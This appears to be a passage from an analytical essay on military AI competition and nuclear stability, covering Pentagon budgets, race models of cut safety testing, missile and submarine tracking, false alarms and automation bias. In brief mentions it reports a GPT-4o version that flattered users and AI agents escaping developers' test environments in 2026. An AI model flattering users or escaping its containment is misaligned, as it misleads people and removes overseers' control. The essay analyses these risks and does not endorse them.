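Scharre still held this view in October 2025, when he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that this was "clearly not an arms race". He put AI at about 1% of the defence budget and said that the Pentagon's real priority, judging by its spending, was the F-35 fighter. He preferred to call it an adoption competition. If American AI companies are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but the American military is five to ten years behind those companies, their lead gives the military no advantage. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil two months after the interview and was using Claude in a war within half a year,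 so his estimate of the military's delay now looks too long for office work and planning, though it may still be about right for weapons.

A small share of the budget is weaker evidence against a race than it looks. Wallace's test is about growth, and an item that makes up 1% of a budget can double every year for several years before it changes the total much. Software is also cheap for what it does. A $1,500 guidance kit can make a drone several times more likely to hit its target, so rivals could compete hard without spending much.

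### The 2027 budget

In late 2025 the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office for drones and other autonomous systems, with $225 million. For 2027 it requested $54.6 billion for the group, more than 240 times as much, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. That is about 3.6% of the total request of $1.5 trillion, or five times the share that Bloomberg Government found for AI in 2020, though the group's budget also covers a lot besides AI, including drones. ExecutiveGov puts the request for all drones and defences against them at more than $74 billion, triple the 2026 level. The broadest category, "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", comes to $102.5 billion in the Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview*.

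The whole defence budget would grow by 42%, according to the defence publisher Janes, far more than Wallace's 10%. But $350 billion of the request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget bills with a simple majority, as does most of the autonomous warfare group's money (Breaking Defense, 2026). By July, senior Republicans on the spending committees were sceptical of the idea, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026). Without the $350 billion, the budget would grow by about 9% before inflation, so whether the United States passes Wallace's test could depend on reconciliation.

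The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into regular funding. The committee calls its bill the largest regular defence budget in American history, adjusted for inflation, but the *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts it at 3.22% of national income, well below the Cold War average.

AI software has done less well than drones in funding. Lackey points out that an $87.6 billion emergency request in June included no dedicated money for it, although President Trump had ordered the national security establishment to speed up its use of AI that same month. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey acknowledges that his employer sells military planning software, so he has a reason to complain. But Pentagon officials also told DefenseScoop that about $70 billion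 in drone money was all for existing systems and technologies, so the plan is mostly to buy more of what already works.

China's spending is much harder to measure. In December 2026 the Pentagon said that China spends nearly $1 trillion a year in equivalent terms and increases that by up to 15% annually, according to Newsroom America's *Deputy Secretary of War Feinberg Releases Economic Analysis of Trump's FY27 Budget* (2026). The Pentagon was using the figure to argue for an increase in its own budget. The Chinese government reported a rise of 7.2% in 2025, to roughly $250 billion, which is above Wallace's normal range but short of an arms race. Neither figure shows AI spending separately. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University used purchasing records to estimate that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and there is no newer reliable public figure.

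Wallace's test also requires that the rivalry cause the increase. The Senate committee names China first among the threats that justify its bill, but it also names Russia, Iran and North Korea, and says that operations in 2026 revealed how low American munitions stocks were. Some of the increase is therefore a response to the war with Iran and would have happened even if China had bought nothing.

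American officials talk as though they were racing. The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title, and RealClearWorld's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) criticises the plan for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, released an "AI First" strategy and a few days later quoted Elon Musk's advice to "accelerate like hell". By September, President Trump was planning an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, according to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*. China's public language is milder. Days after the US action plan was released, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI, although the Chinese military was buying AI at the time.

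According to an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, there are so many AI statistics that a careful selection can support any story. The figures here suggest that the US government has proposed spending on drones at a rate typical of an arms race, that Congress has agreed to only part of it, and that outsiders can't tell whether China is responding in kind. Scharre's argument still holds for AI software alone.

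### The security dilemma

States can make each other less safe without passing Wallace's test. Scharre thinks military AI is better described as a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the classic account in 1978. Charles Glaser later pointed out that weakening a rival's security isn't necessarily bad, since it may deter the rival from attacking. The harm comes if the rival responds and both states end up no safer, and either poorer or facing a worse kind of war. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly out of fear of French research. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained much.

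Jervis expected the security dilemma to be milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes the second condition hard to meet, because the software that steers a drone into an invading tank can also steer one into a tank parked in its own country. States also cannot easily judge how good a rival's software is. Scharre told Rodriguez that governments can count tanks and aircraft and decide not to fight a stronger opponent, but they may have no way to compare two swarming algorithms except by fighting.

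The evidence on whether attack or defence benefits more is mixed. Drones over the front in Ukraine make it hard for either army to gather troops unseen for an assault, which helps to explain why the lines have moved so little. At sea, however, Ukraine used explosive drone boats costing a few tens of millions of dollars to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. A state with a long coastline and an expensive navy could reasonably feel less safe when its neighbour buys such boats, whatever their stated purpose.

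### Weapons fielded too early

Scharre also worries that fear of falling behind will lead armed forces to field AI before they have tested it properly. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow that can form around the rotors. That airflow later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

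The case shows that rushing is dangerous. It doesn't show that competition with China will cause rushing, because the deadline came from the budget and not from a foreign rival, but it makes it easy to believe that competition could. Armed forces are also used to accidents, which accounted for nearly a third of American military deaths between 2006 and 2020. An organisation that accepts those losses as part of preparing for war may accept unreliable software too.

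Slow procurement doesn't prevent rushed testing. The F-35 took 25 years from first idea to first deployment, yet the Pentagon started producing it before the first test flight. The Pentagon could also spend years arguing over contracts for an AI system and then rush the testing, especially because the office that oversees its rules on responsible AI has so few people.

### When cutting safety pays

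The greater the advantage of being first rather than second, the more tempting it is to skip tests. The following invented numbers illustrate this.

Two states are developing the same system, and each has a 50% chance of finishing first. If one skips its safety tests, its chance rises to 60%, but it also adds a 5% chance of an accident with a loss of 100. Its expected loss from accidents therefore rises by 5.

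If being first is worth 10 more than being second, the extra ten percentage points in the chance of being first are worth only 1, and skipping the tests loses 4 on average. If being first is worth 100 more, the extra points are worth 10, and skipping the tests gains 5 on average. Skipping breaks even when the difference is 50, so the state should skip the tests only if the difference is larger than that.

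The rival can do the same calculation. If both states skip their tests, each returns to a 50% chance of winning but now runs a 5% risk of an accident. Both would be better off if both tested. But a state that resumes testing alone drops to a 40% chance of winning, so with a prize of 100, neither wants to resume first.

This is why it matters whether the value of AI is continuous or binary, the distinction Horowitz and Kahn drew between AI and the bomb. If its value is continuous, a state that finishes three months late has slightly worse tools for three months, and the prize is closer to 10. If it is binary, the state that finishes second may never recover, and the prize is closer to 100. Most military uses of AI today have continuous value, though cyberattacks are a partial exception.

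### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the same reasoning into a formal model in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is high, capability affects who wins much more than risk-taking does.

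A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between them. At an enmity of 0, the teams don't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore has the same effect as the size of the prize in the illustration above.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds a chance ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, it has a 1/n chance of winning, so the expected loss is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives a safety level of µ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. Safety falls with more teams or more enmity.

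The teams might instead know only their own capabilities, or everyone's. This table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to give the chance of disaster when µ is 1.5.

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
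| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own capabilities or each other's. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose and takes more risks with safety, and if every team is weak, one that took those risks wins. When everyone's capability is public, a leader far ahead can be careful, but one with a rival just behind has to cut safety until the rival would gain nothing by cutting its own further.

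Adding more teams usually raises the risk too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because at least one of the five is likely to be strong enough to win safely.

Secrecy hides a state's progress only from its rival, so it moves two hostile teams from the table's last column to the middle one and lowers the risk only from 52% to 50%. The risk falls much more when teams don't know their own strength, but no government can arrange that. Secrecy also has drawbacks that the model omits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, and that secrecy makes public debate about the dangers harder. It also predicts that the United States and China will find it harder to cooperate on safety research.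 Armstrong and colleagues would count that as a loss, because they recommend building trust to reduce enmity.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI companies that share the risk of a catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize, and finds that a different kind of openness would help. If all the companies published their discoveries at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace that was best for them as a group. This doesn't conflict with the result from Armstrong and colleagues, because their teams learn only who is ahead, while Gan's companies learn how to catch up. Gan acknowledges that real open-weight releases come late and leave out much of the method.

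Gan also tries to measure how much of the danger comes from the prize. In the main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Removing the competition for the prize closes more than nine-tenths of that gap, or about two-thirds under a more cautious division of the causes. The 75% is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so the percentages are illustrative. The ranking of the causes is more informative. In this scenario, companies hurry mainly because they want to win, and less because they ignore the harm their haste could do to others.

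Both models fit a race to superintelligence much better than they fit ordinary military AI, because in both, one winner takes the prize and one accident ruins everybody. A drone that attacks the wrong target is a disaster for the people nearby, but the war and the competition go on.

### Could the prize be nearly all or nothing?

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about how much an advanced AI would be worth to the first state to get it. The think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned their papers, including one on arms control by Vaynman and Volpe.

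The argument that the winner would get almost everything depends on AI that improves itself. By METR's latest estimate, the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, so a developer six months ahead has models that can handle tasks about three times as long as its rival's can. If both sides keep improving at the same rate, the ratio stays at three. But if the leader's better models also speed up its research, the gap widens, and a small lead could become enormous. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, writes that enthusiasts expect the winner to get unstoppable weapons, impenetrable defences, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate a rival's politics.

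Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, expected in 2025 that AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He fears that a state might attack first if it thought a rival was about to gain an unstoppable cyberweapon or a way to disable its nuclear forces. He also gives evidence that competition for a lead already affects safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did, and outside testers got days or weeks with new models, whereas companies had sometimes held earlier models back for many months. He concedes that some of that change came from better testing procedures. But companies were also releasing models with flaws they could have found, such as a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users so much that OpenAI withdrew it.

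The Stanford political scientist James Fearon doubts that the military prize could be so large. A state that can destroy some of an invader's cities is very dangerous to invade, however good the invader's drones are. He points to North Korea, which no country dares to invade even though it has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States. Even if AI made a rival's economy many times larger, conquering a nuclear state would be no safer. In the illustration, nuclear weapons keep the prize well below 100.

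Fearon adds that turning an invention into a capability takes time. An AI could design a brilliant drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, agree on thousands of details and train forces to use it, and rivals could respond in the meantime. This is close to Horowitz's view of adoption.

Fearon's argument is strongest on the conquest of nuclear powers, assuming that AI doesn't let an attacker destroy or block their nuclear weapons. It is much less reassuring for countries without such weapons. He accepts that AI could help a state seize territory from these countries, and mentions that drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. A government might also want to be first for large non-military gains, such as control of the world's most profitable industry.

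Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before very advanced AI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals have and assume the worst. In her view, a faster race, usually seen as a danger, would shorten this period, provided states could see enough of each other's progress to keep their expectations realistic. She also hopes advanced AI would help governments foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement.

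Most of this depends on her assumption that states will be open. She admits they may not want to be, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides could lose out. Recent events count against the assumption. American companies hold back their strongest models, and China has proposed banning exports of AI agents built for national defence. According to Fearon's paper, wars are also so rare and complicated that there is very little data for testing a forecast of one, so nobody could tell whether an AI's predictions were any good. The Soviet Union tried something similar in the 1980s with VRYAN, a system meant to warn of an American attack. According to Scharre, its data was worthless because KGB officers earned credit for sending in reports.

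Mueller thinks that stability will depend less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. A government convinced that it is about to lose everything might attack or sabotage its rival's AI programme, even if the rival was far from success. He compares this with Japan's decision to go to war in 1941, when its leaders thought waiting would be worse. But China's leaders may not see the race that way. They might let the Americans make the expensive discoveries, then copy them and try to use them better, as the American and Japanese navies did with Britain's aircraft carrier.

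The illustration gives the same result for safety. A state that believes being first is worth 100 will skip its safety tests even if the true value is 10, and will lose 4 on average by doing so. Mueller therefore advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate what AI will do for it. He doubts that the American government could lower expectations much even if it tried, because AI companies get more attention and want to attract investors.

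## Nuclear retaliation: whether AI has an equivalent and whether it weakens the original

James Fearon argues that no lead in AI makes it safe to invade a nuclear power. His argument depends on that power's weapons surviving an attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that if AI undermined deterrence by making those weapons vulnerable, the leading state could threaten its rivals in ways that no state can now.

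### When striking first pays

A government in a crisis might attack first simply because it expects its rival to attack anyway. Let F be its loss from a war that it starts, S its loss if the rival strikes first, and q the chance, as the government sees it, that the rival will attack. If it waits, it loses S with probability q and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is qS. Striking first costs F for certain. It therefore pays when qS is greater than F, or:

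q > F/S

Secure retaliation stabilised the Cold War by keeping F, the damage a government would suffer if it struck first, close to S, the damage it would suffer if the enemy struck first. Suppose S is 100 and F is 95, because a first strike would destroy some of the enemy's land-based missiles but none of the submarines that would retaliate. Striking first then reduces the expected damage only if the government is more than 95% sure that an attack is coming, and leaders in a crisis are rarely that sure. If better tracking lets the government find and destroy most of the enemy's forces, F might fall to 40, and striking first would reduce the expected damage whenever the government is more than 40% sure of an attack.

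The state whose forces are easier to track still has an F of 95, so it gains little by striking first, but it knows that its rival now needs much less provocation to do so. It may build more weapons, or prepare to launch them at the first warning. The rival sees these preparations and raises its estimate of q. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and it can lead to a war that neither side wanted.

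No leader can measure these quantities, and a leader who expected to lose only 40 would still be choosing a catastrophe. But the condition helps explain the 1972 limits on missile defence, since good defences would have lowered F.

### Whether AI could provide assured retaliation

Assured retaliation requires weapons that can survive a surprise attack, get past the enemy's defences and do unbearable damage. The enemy also has to know beforehand that they can do this.

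AI models could easily survive a first strike, because a government can keep copies in many bunkers. But a model can do damage only through other systems, such as drones or computer networks. An enemy can shoot down drones or bomb the factories that make them. A cyberattack on a power grid could be devastating, but unlike a nuclear warhead, it relies on software flaws that the defender may have repaired without the attacker noticing.

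It is also hard to show a rival what an AI capability can do. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) argues that secrecy and the opacity of the systems are obstacles. The United States could test a missile in view of Soviet ships without making the missile less useful, but if it showed China a flaw in Chinese networks, China would fix the flaw.

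Lonergan adds that a deterrent threat must come with reassurance, since a rival that expects punishment either way has no reason to hold back. Fast, autonomous systems may make punishment more certain, but they make reassurance harder if the rival doubts that anyone can call them off. She thinks states will find it easier to deter particular uses of AI than its use in general, as they have with cyberattacks.

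Without assured retaliation, two AI powers might have good reason to strike first in a non-nuclear conflict. Suppose a state would lose 30 units if its rival launched a surprise attack on its satellites and networks, but only 10 if it launched such an attack first. It would then do better to attack if it thought its rival was more than 33% likely to attack. Much less is at stake than in a nuclear war, but the threshold is also much lower. This applies only to AI that helps one side land a sudden, disabling blow, not to software that translates messages or plans deliveries.

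The United States, China and Russia also have a reason not to attack satellites, because doing so could lead to nuclear war. Much of the stability between nuclear-armed AI rivals therefore comes from their nuclear weapons, and rivals without them lack that source of stability. Even between nuclear powers, a lot of fighting can still occur. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that the war in Ukraine may be an example of the "stability-instability paradox", in which Russia and the West do each other serious harm because each expects the other to avoid nuclear escalation.

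### Finding missiles on land

China's nuclear strategy depends on enough of its missiles surviving a first strike, and Chinese researchers worry that AI will help the United States find them. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. China has about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed. China has dispersed its forces to protect them, and has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts as part of this effort.

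Other missile launchers are heavy trucks that survive by driving out of their base and hiding. Satellites, drones and intercepted signals each give an enemy partial evidence of where the trucks are, but people are slow to combine it. AI could do so in near real time, and the enemy could then destroy the trucks with precise conventional weapons.

*An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) compares military tracking to the apps that American car insurers offer. Drivers who install one get a discount, and the insurer uses the phone's location to learn how fast they pull away from traffic lights and how they drive after an hour in a pub. It can also tell whether a parent or a teenager is at the wheel. Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, thinks armed forces are learning to follow missiles, aircraft carriers and leaders in much the same way. Unlike a driver who installs the app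 voluntarily, a missile crew tries to leave no trace. Bracken's answer is that armed forces can use hacked phones and sensors in space, though a crew can leave its phones behind.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz raises the more basic objection that finding a launcher isn't enough to destroy it. Someone has to pass its location to a weapon, and the weapon has to get there before the launcher moves.

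To illustrate the effect of this delay with invented numbers, suppose that a launcher drives at 40 km/h and a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km. If the attacker's commanders take 20 minutes to decide after seeing the launcher and their missile flies for 30, the launcher could be 33 km away from where they saw it. They would have to hit an area more than 120 times what one warhead covers. Launchers keep mostly to roads, so the real area would be smaller, but still large.

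Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could cut the time for an American nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". This is a rival's estimate. Even if it were right, the area where the launcher could be in the illustration would still be about 50 times what one warhead covers, because the missile's flight would take just as long. The launcher is in much more danger from a weapon that arrives within five minutes of the sighting, because it can have driven only about 3 km by then. To strike that quickly, the attacker would need armed drones or aircraft nearby that could survive over enemy territory.

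An attacker also needs to destroy nearly every launcher at about the same time. If there are 100 launchers and it has a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the others, its chance of destroying them all is only 37%. A single surviving missile could destroy a city. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the pseudonymous blogger pimpale argues that missile defence would have to stop the surviving missiles, and that the 44 American interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success, are nowhere near enough. Pimpale thinks AI could make it affordable to put about 100,000 interceptors in space. Far fewer missiles would then get through, but rivals would see the interceptors being launched and have time to respond.

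Tracking matters less in a surprise peacetime attack because Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons until an alert, as pimpale notes. A state that fears such an attack can send its launchers out earlier, but its rival may take that as preparation for war.

The defender can use AI too. Lonergan cites Edward Geist, who thinks AI may act as a "fog of war machine" that helps armies deceive each other more than it helps them see each other. Decoy launchers and false radio traffic are cheap compared with real missiles, and an algorithm trained to recognise launchers may be easy to fool with something absent from its training data.

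Even unreliable tracking can have serious effects if the other side believes it works. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report from the think tank FPRI, Bracken argued that states build larger nuclear forces to make up for rivals' better tracking. China's arsenal is on course to reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030. Satellite images revealed its missile silo fields in 2021, before the current wave of AI models, so fear of AI can't have started the build-up, though it may help to sustain it.

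### Finding submarines

Submarines are the best reason to think that F will stay high. However, *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) warns that a combination of new technologies could find and track submarines as well as mobile launchers and bombers, weakening deterrence and setting off an arms race. Navies could place sensors on the seabed at chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use AI to pick out a submarine's faint noise. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, an American naval research project that tried to train algorithms to track better than people can.

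Horowitz doubts that underwater drones will make the oceans transparent. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a drone that hears a submarine can't easily report it without surfacing. Small drones also have small batteries, while a nuclear-powered submarine can stay at sea for months. Even at the chokepoints that British and Chinese submarines have to pass through, Horowitz thinks detection would take too many sensors without advances in batteries and miniature electronics.

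Finding submarines is harder in the open ocean. Suppose that a submarine patrols an area of 5 million square kilometres and each sensor can detect it from 5 km away. Covering the area would take more than 60,000 sensors. If AI software alone doubled the range, about 16,000 would be enough, but a navy would still have to build, power and connect them while its rival looked for ways to disable them.

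Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examines quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics as ways to detect submarines. Sanchez finds a real but incremental improvement only from AI that processes sound from passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, and concludes that none of these technologies will meaningfully threaten currently survivable submarine fleets in the near term. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also finds that the laws of physics still make submarines hard to detect.

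David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, disagrees, writing that submarines "will no longer move unseen". The physical arguments against this are stronger, at least for the next few years, but they are less reassuring for China than for the United States. Chinese submarines are noisier and have fewer ways into the open ocean, so a modest improvement in sonar could matter more to them.

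### False alarms

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Relations were very tense, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. But Petrov thought five missiles was far too few for an American first strike, and the radars on the ground had not picked up any. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds, not missiles.

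Petrov had good reason to doubt the satellite warning because he understood what an American first strike would be trying to achieve and could check a separate instrument. An AI system might have neither advantage. Developers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to learn from. An enemy could hack it or feed it false signals. If it usually worked well, a military might put fewer officers on watch, or the officers might stop questioning it.

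Horowitz asks why any military would take that risk. Armed forces test their systems strictly, want them to work, and want to keep control of their most destructive weapons. People also make mistakes, especially when tired, and an algorithm that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points out that American early-warning systems are already partly automated and AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

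The United States requires two independent methods, such as satellites and radar, to confirm an attack. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp ask in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) whether the country should also require two AI systems with different algorithms and training data.

An example shows the value of a second system. Suppose an AI system watches for signs that a rival is about to attack. It detects 99% of real preparations and gives a false alarm on 1% of days without any. Before any alarm, leaders put the chance of an imminent attack at 1 in 10,000 on a calm day and 10% on the worst day of a crisis. The table shows how likely they should consider an attack after an alarm in each case.

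| | One system raises an alarm | A second, independent system agrees | The second system finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 1% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Worst day of a crisis | 92% | 99.9% | 10% |

A single alarm on a calm day is almost certainly false, but in the crisis it raises q to 92%. Leaders whose F is 95 should still wait, and the second system may then show that nothing is happening. Leaders whose F is 40 will already have passed their threshold at the first alarm. Secure retaliation therefore gives people time to discover a mistake.

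All of this assumes that the two systems make their mistakes independently. Two algorithms that learned from similar simulations might both misclassify the same unusual event, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that either was right. Petrov's radar was a better check because it detected missiles by a different physical method.

The wording of an alarm also matters. Scharre and Depp give the example of an algorithm that detects a missile being fuelled. An analyst who sees the label "fueling" may look for more evidence, but the label "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that the images alone may not support.

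AI could also help leaders choose a response. Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, thinks this might be an improvement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), he says that a president facing an incoming attack has a few minutes and a short list of prepared options. An AI tool might work out the effects of a different option, such as one that spares a particular city. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, fears that such tools will give commanders a list that leaves out creative solutions. Ford's comparison of AI with a rushed president is more realistic once missiles are in the air. Kimball compares AI with people who have time to think, which fits the days beforehand better, when a diplomatic solution may still be possible.

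### Nuclear weapons without crews

Leaders who trusted AI enough might put nuclear weapons on drones. In 2018 Putin described Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that in theory could wait for years near an enemy's coast. Horowitz notes that people disagree about whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. Putin said in October 2025, however, that Russia had tested it. Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers.

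Nuclear missiles, like drones, have no crew, but launching one is a decision to attack. A government could send a nuclear-armed drone on patrol without having decided to use the weapon, and would then have to rely on the drone's software and radio link. Scharre and Depp, in War on the Rocks, show how easily these can fail. In 2011 the United States lost contact with a secret RQ-170 stealth drone over Afghanistan, and it ended up in Iranian hands. In 2017 a small Army drone lost its link in southern Arizona and flew more than 600 miles to Denver.

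Horowitz accepts the danger but points to a possible benefit. A state with few nuclear weapons may fear that an enemy will destroy them at their bases. If drones could keep some of them in the air or at sea for months, the state would be more certain of being able to retaliate and have less reason to panic. Horowitz still expects most states to refuse to put nuclear weapons on drones because they care so much about control, though he admits that Russia is a major exception. American commanders have sounded reluctant. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted people aboard the new B-21 when it carried nuclear weapons.

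This danger is real but easier to avoid than the others. A state that can afford ordinary submarines or more missiles can usually secure its ability to retaliate without giving up control.

### The speed of conventional war

AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if it is kept out of nuclear weapons systems. If it makes conventional war much faster, leaders may fear losing, or being killed, before they can make a considered decision. They might then adopt *launch on warning*, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, or let junior commanders fire without asking for approval. Fear and haste also make people rely on quick intuition instead of careful reasoning.

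Horowitz thinks that a quick conventional defeat would not necessarily take away a nuclear state's ability to retaliate, and that nuclear states' war plans already assume that things have gone badly and time is short. But some countries use the same command networks for conventional and nuclear forces, he notes, so an attack on one could look like an attack on the other.

Ford's central argument is that the connection between conventional and nuclear war is more dangerous than AI in nuclear command. Leaders fighting another nuclear power have to win the conventional war while avoiding a nuclear one, and these aims can conflict. For example, destroying a command bunker may help win the conventional war, but if the enemy also uses it to control nuclear weapons, an attack may convince enemy leaders that they must use those weapons or lose them. Software trained to pick the most useful conventional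 targets might recommend striking that bunker, and a person approving dozens of targets an hour might not notice its nuclear role.

That pace is already possible. Ford cites a report that an operator using Project Maven could approve up to 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. A former legal adviser to the Israeli military said that a team of about 20 intelligence officers once needed some 250 days to find 200 to 250 targets, and that AI now does this in a week. Ford says he can't judge from outside whether the people using these systems are merely approving what the software proposes or are just much better at their work.

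Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure connected to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war. That war did not become nuclear, so one such attack need not lead to disaster, but the attack shows that a nuclear power will take that risk.

A cyberattack might be even harder to interpret than a bomb. American and Chinese experts warned in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave the American or Chinese government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Such an accident is easier to imagine now that AI agents have escaped from their developers' test environments, as happened in 2026.

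The most concerning way AI could currently weaken nuclear stability is by speeding up conventional war. Armed forces already use AI to choose conventional targets quickly, and they would use it in a war between nuclear powers. Using AI to track every missile and submarine would require technology that nobody has shown to work.

### Overconfidence, mistrust and calibration

The danger of these uses depends partly on whether people trust AI the right amount. Horowitz expects trust to change in three stages. At first, people trust a new technology too much. After some failures, they trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do, a stage he calls *calibration*.

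The overconfident stage is the most dangerous because of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft even though people were supervising the system. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers monitored a display, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when their other instruments were completely reliable.

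Too little trust can also do harm. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred old muzzle-loading rifles to faster-firing ones that already worked well, which probably hurt their army. A government that distrusted a good warning algorithm might ignore its evidence that another system's alarm was false.

The alarm illustration shows why it matters if leaders trust the system too much or too little. The system gives a false alarm on 1% of days, so after an alarm on the worst day of the crisis, leaders who know this rate put the chance of attack at 92%. Leaders who think the rate is only 0.1% put the chance at 99%. If their F is 95, this misplaced trust is enough to make them strike. Leaders who think the rate is 10% put the chance at 52% and wait, but they would also wait longer if the attack were real. Horowitz suggests slight mistrust may be a useful safeguard against automation bias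 in missile warning.

He recommends training, because his research with Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI are especially prone to overconfidence. But officers in nuclear forces may find it hard to learn how far to trust AI, because people learn this by seeing when a tool is right, and early-warning officers never see a real attack. They can test whether an algorithm recognises a rocket launch, since there are hundreds of launches a year, but not whether it can tell an attack from an accident. The technology also keeps changing, and if a military replaces its model every year, the trust its officers developed in one version may not suit the next.

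Horowitz also argues that slow progress would make armed forces less likely to deploy AI, while fast progress could make it reliable sooner. He sees the greatest risk in between, when systems are good enough to excite commanders but still have serious flaws. Many military uses are probably at that stage now, because the best models have improved very fast but still sometimes fail in unexpected ways.

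### Which states will take risks

Horowitz's main prediction is that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack will take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces. A state with missile submarines safely at sea can wait for confirmation of an attack, while a state that fears losing its nuclear forces in the first half hour has more reason to automate its warning or response, as the Soviet Union did with its Perimeter system. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be most tempted to do this.

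If he is right, better American tracking could increase the United States' own risk of accidental war. It would make China less confident that its missiles would survive, and China might respond by handing more of its nuclear system to AI.

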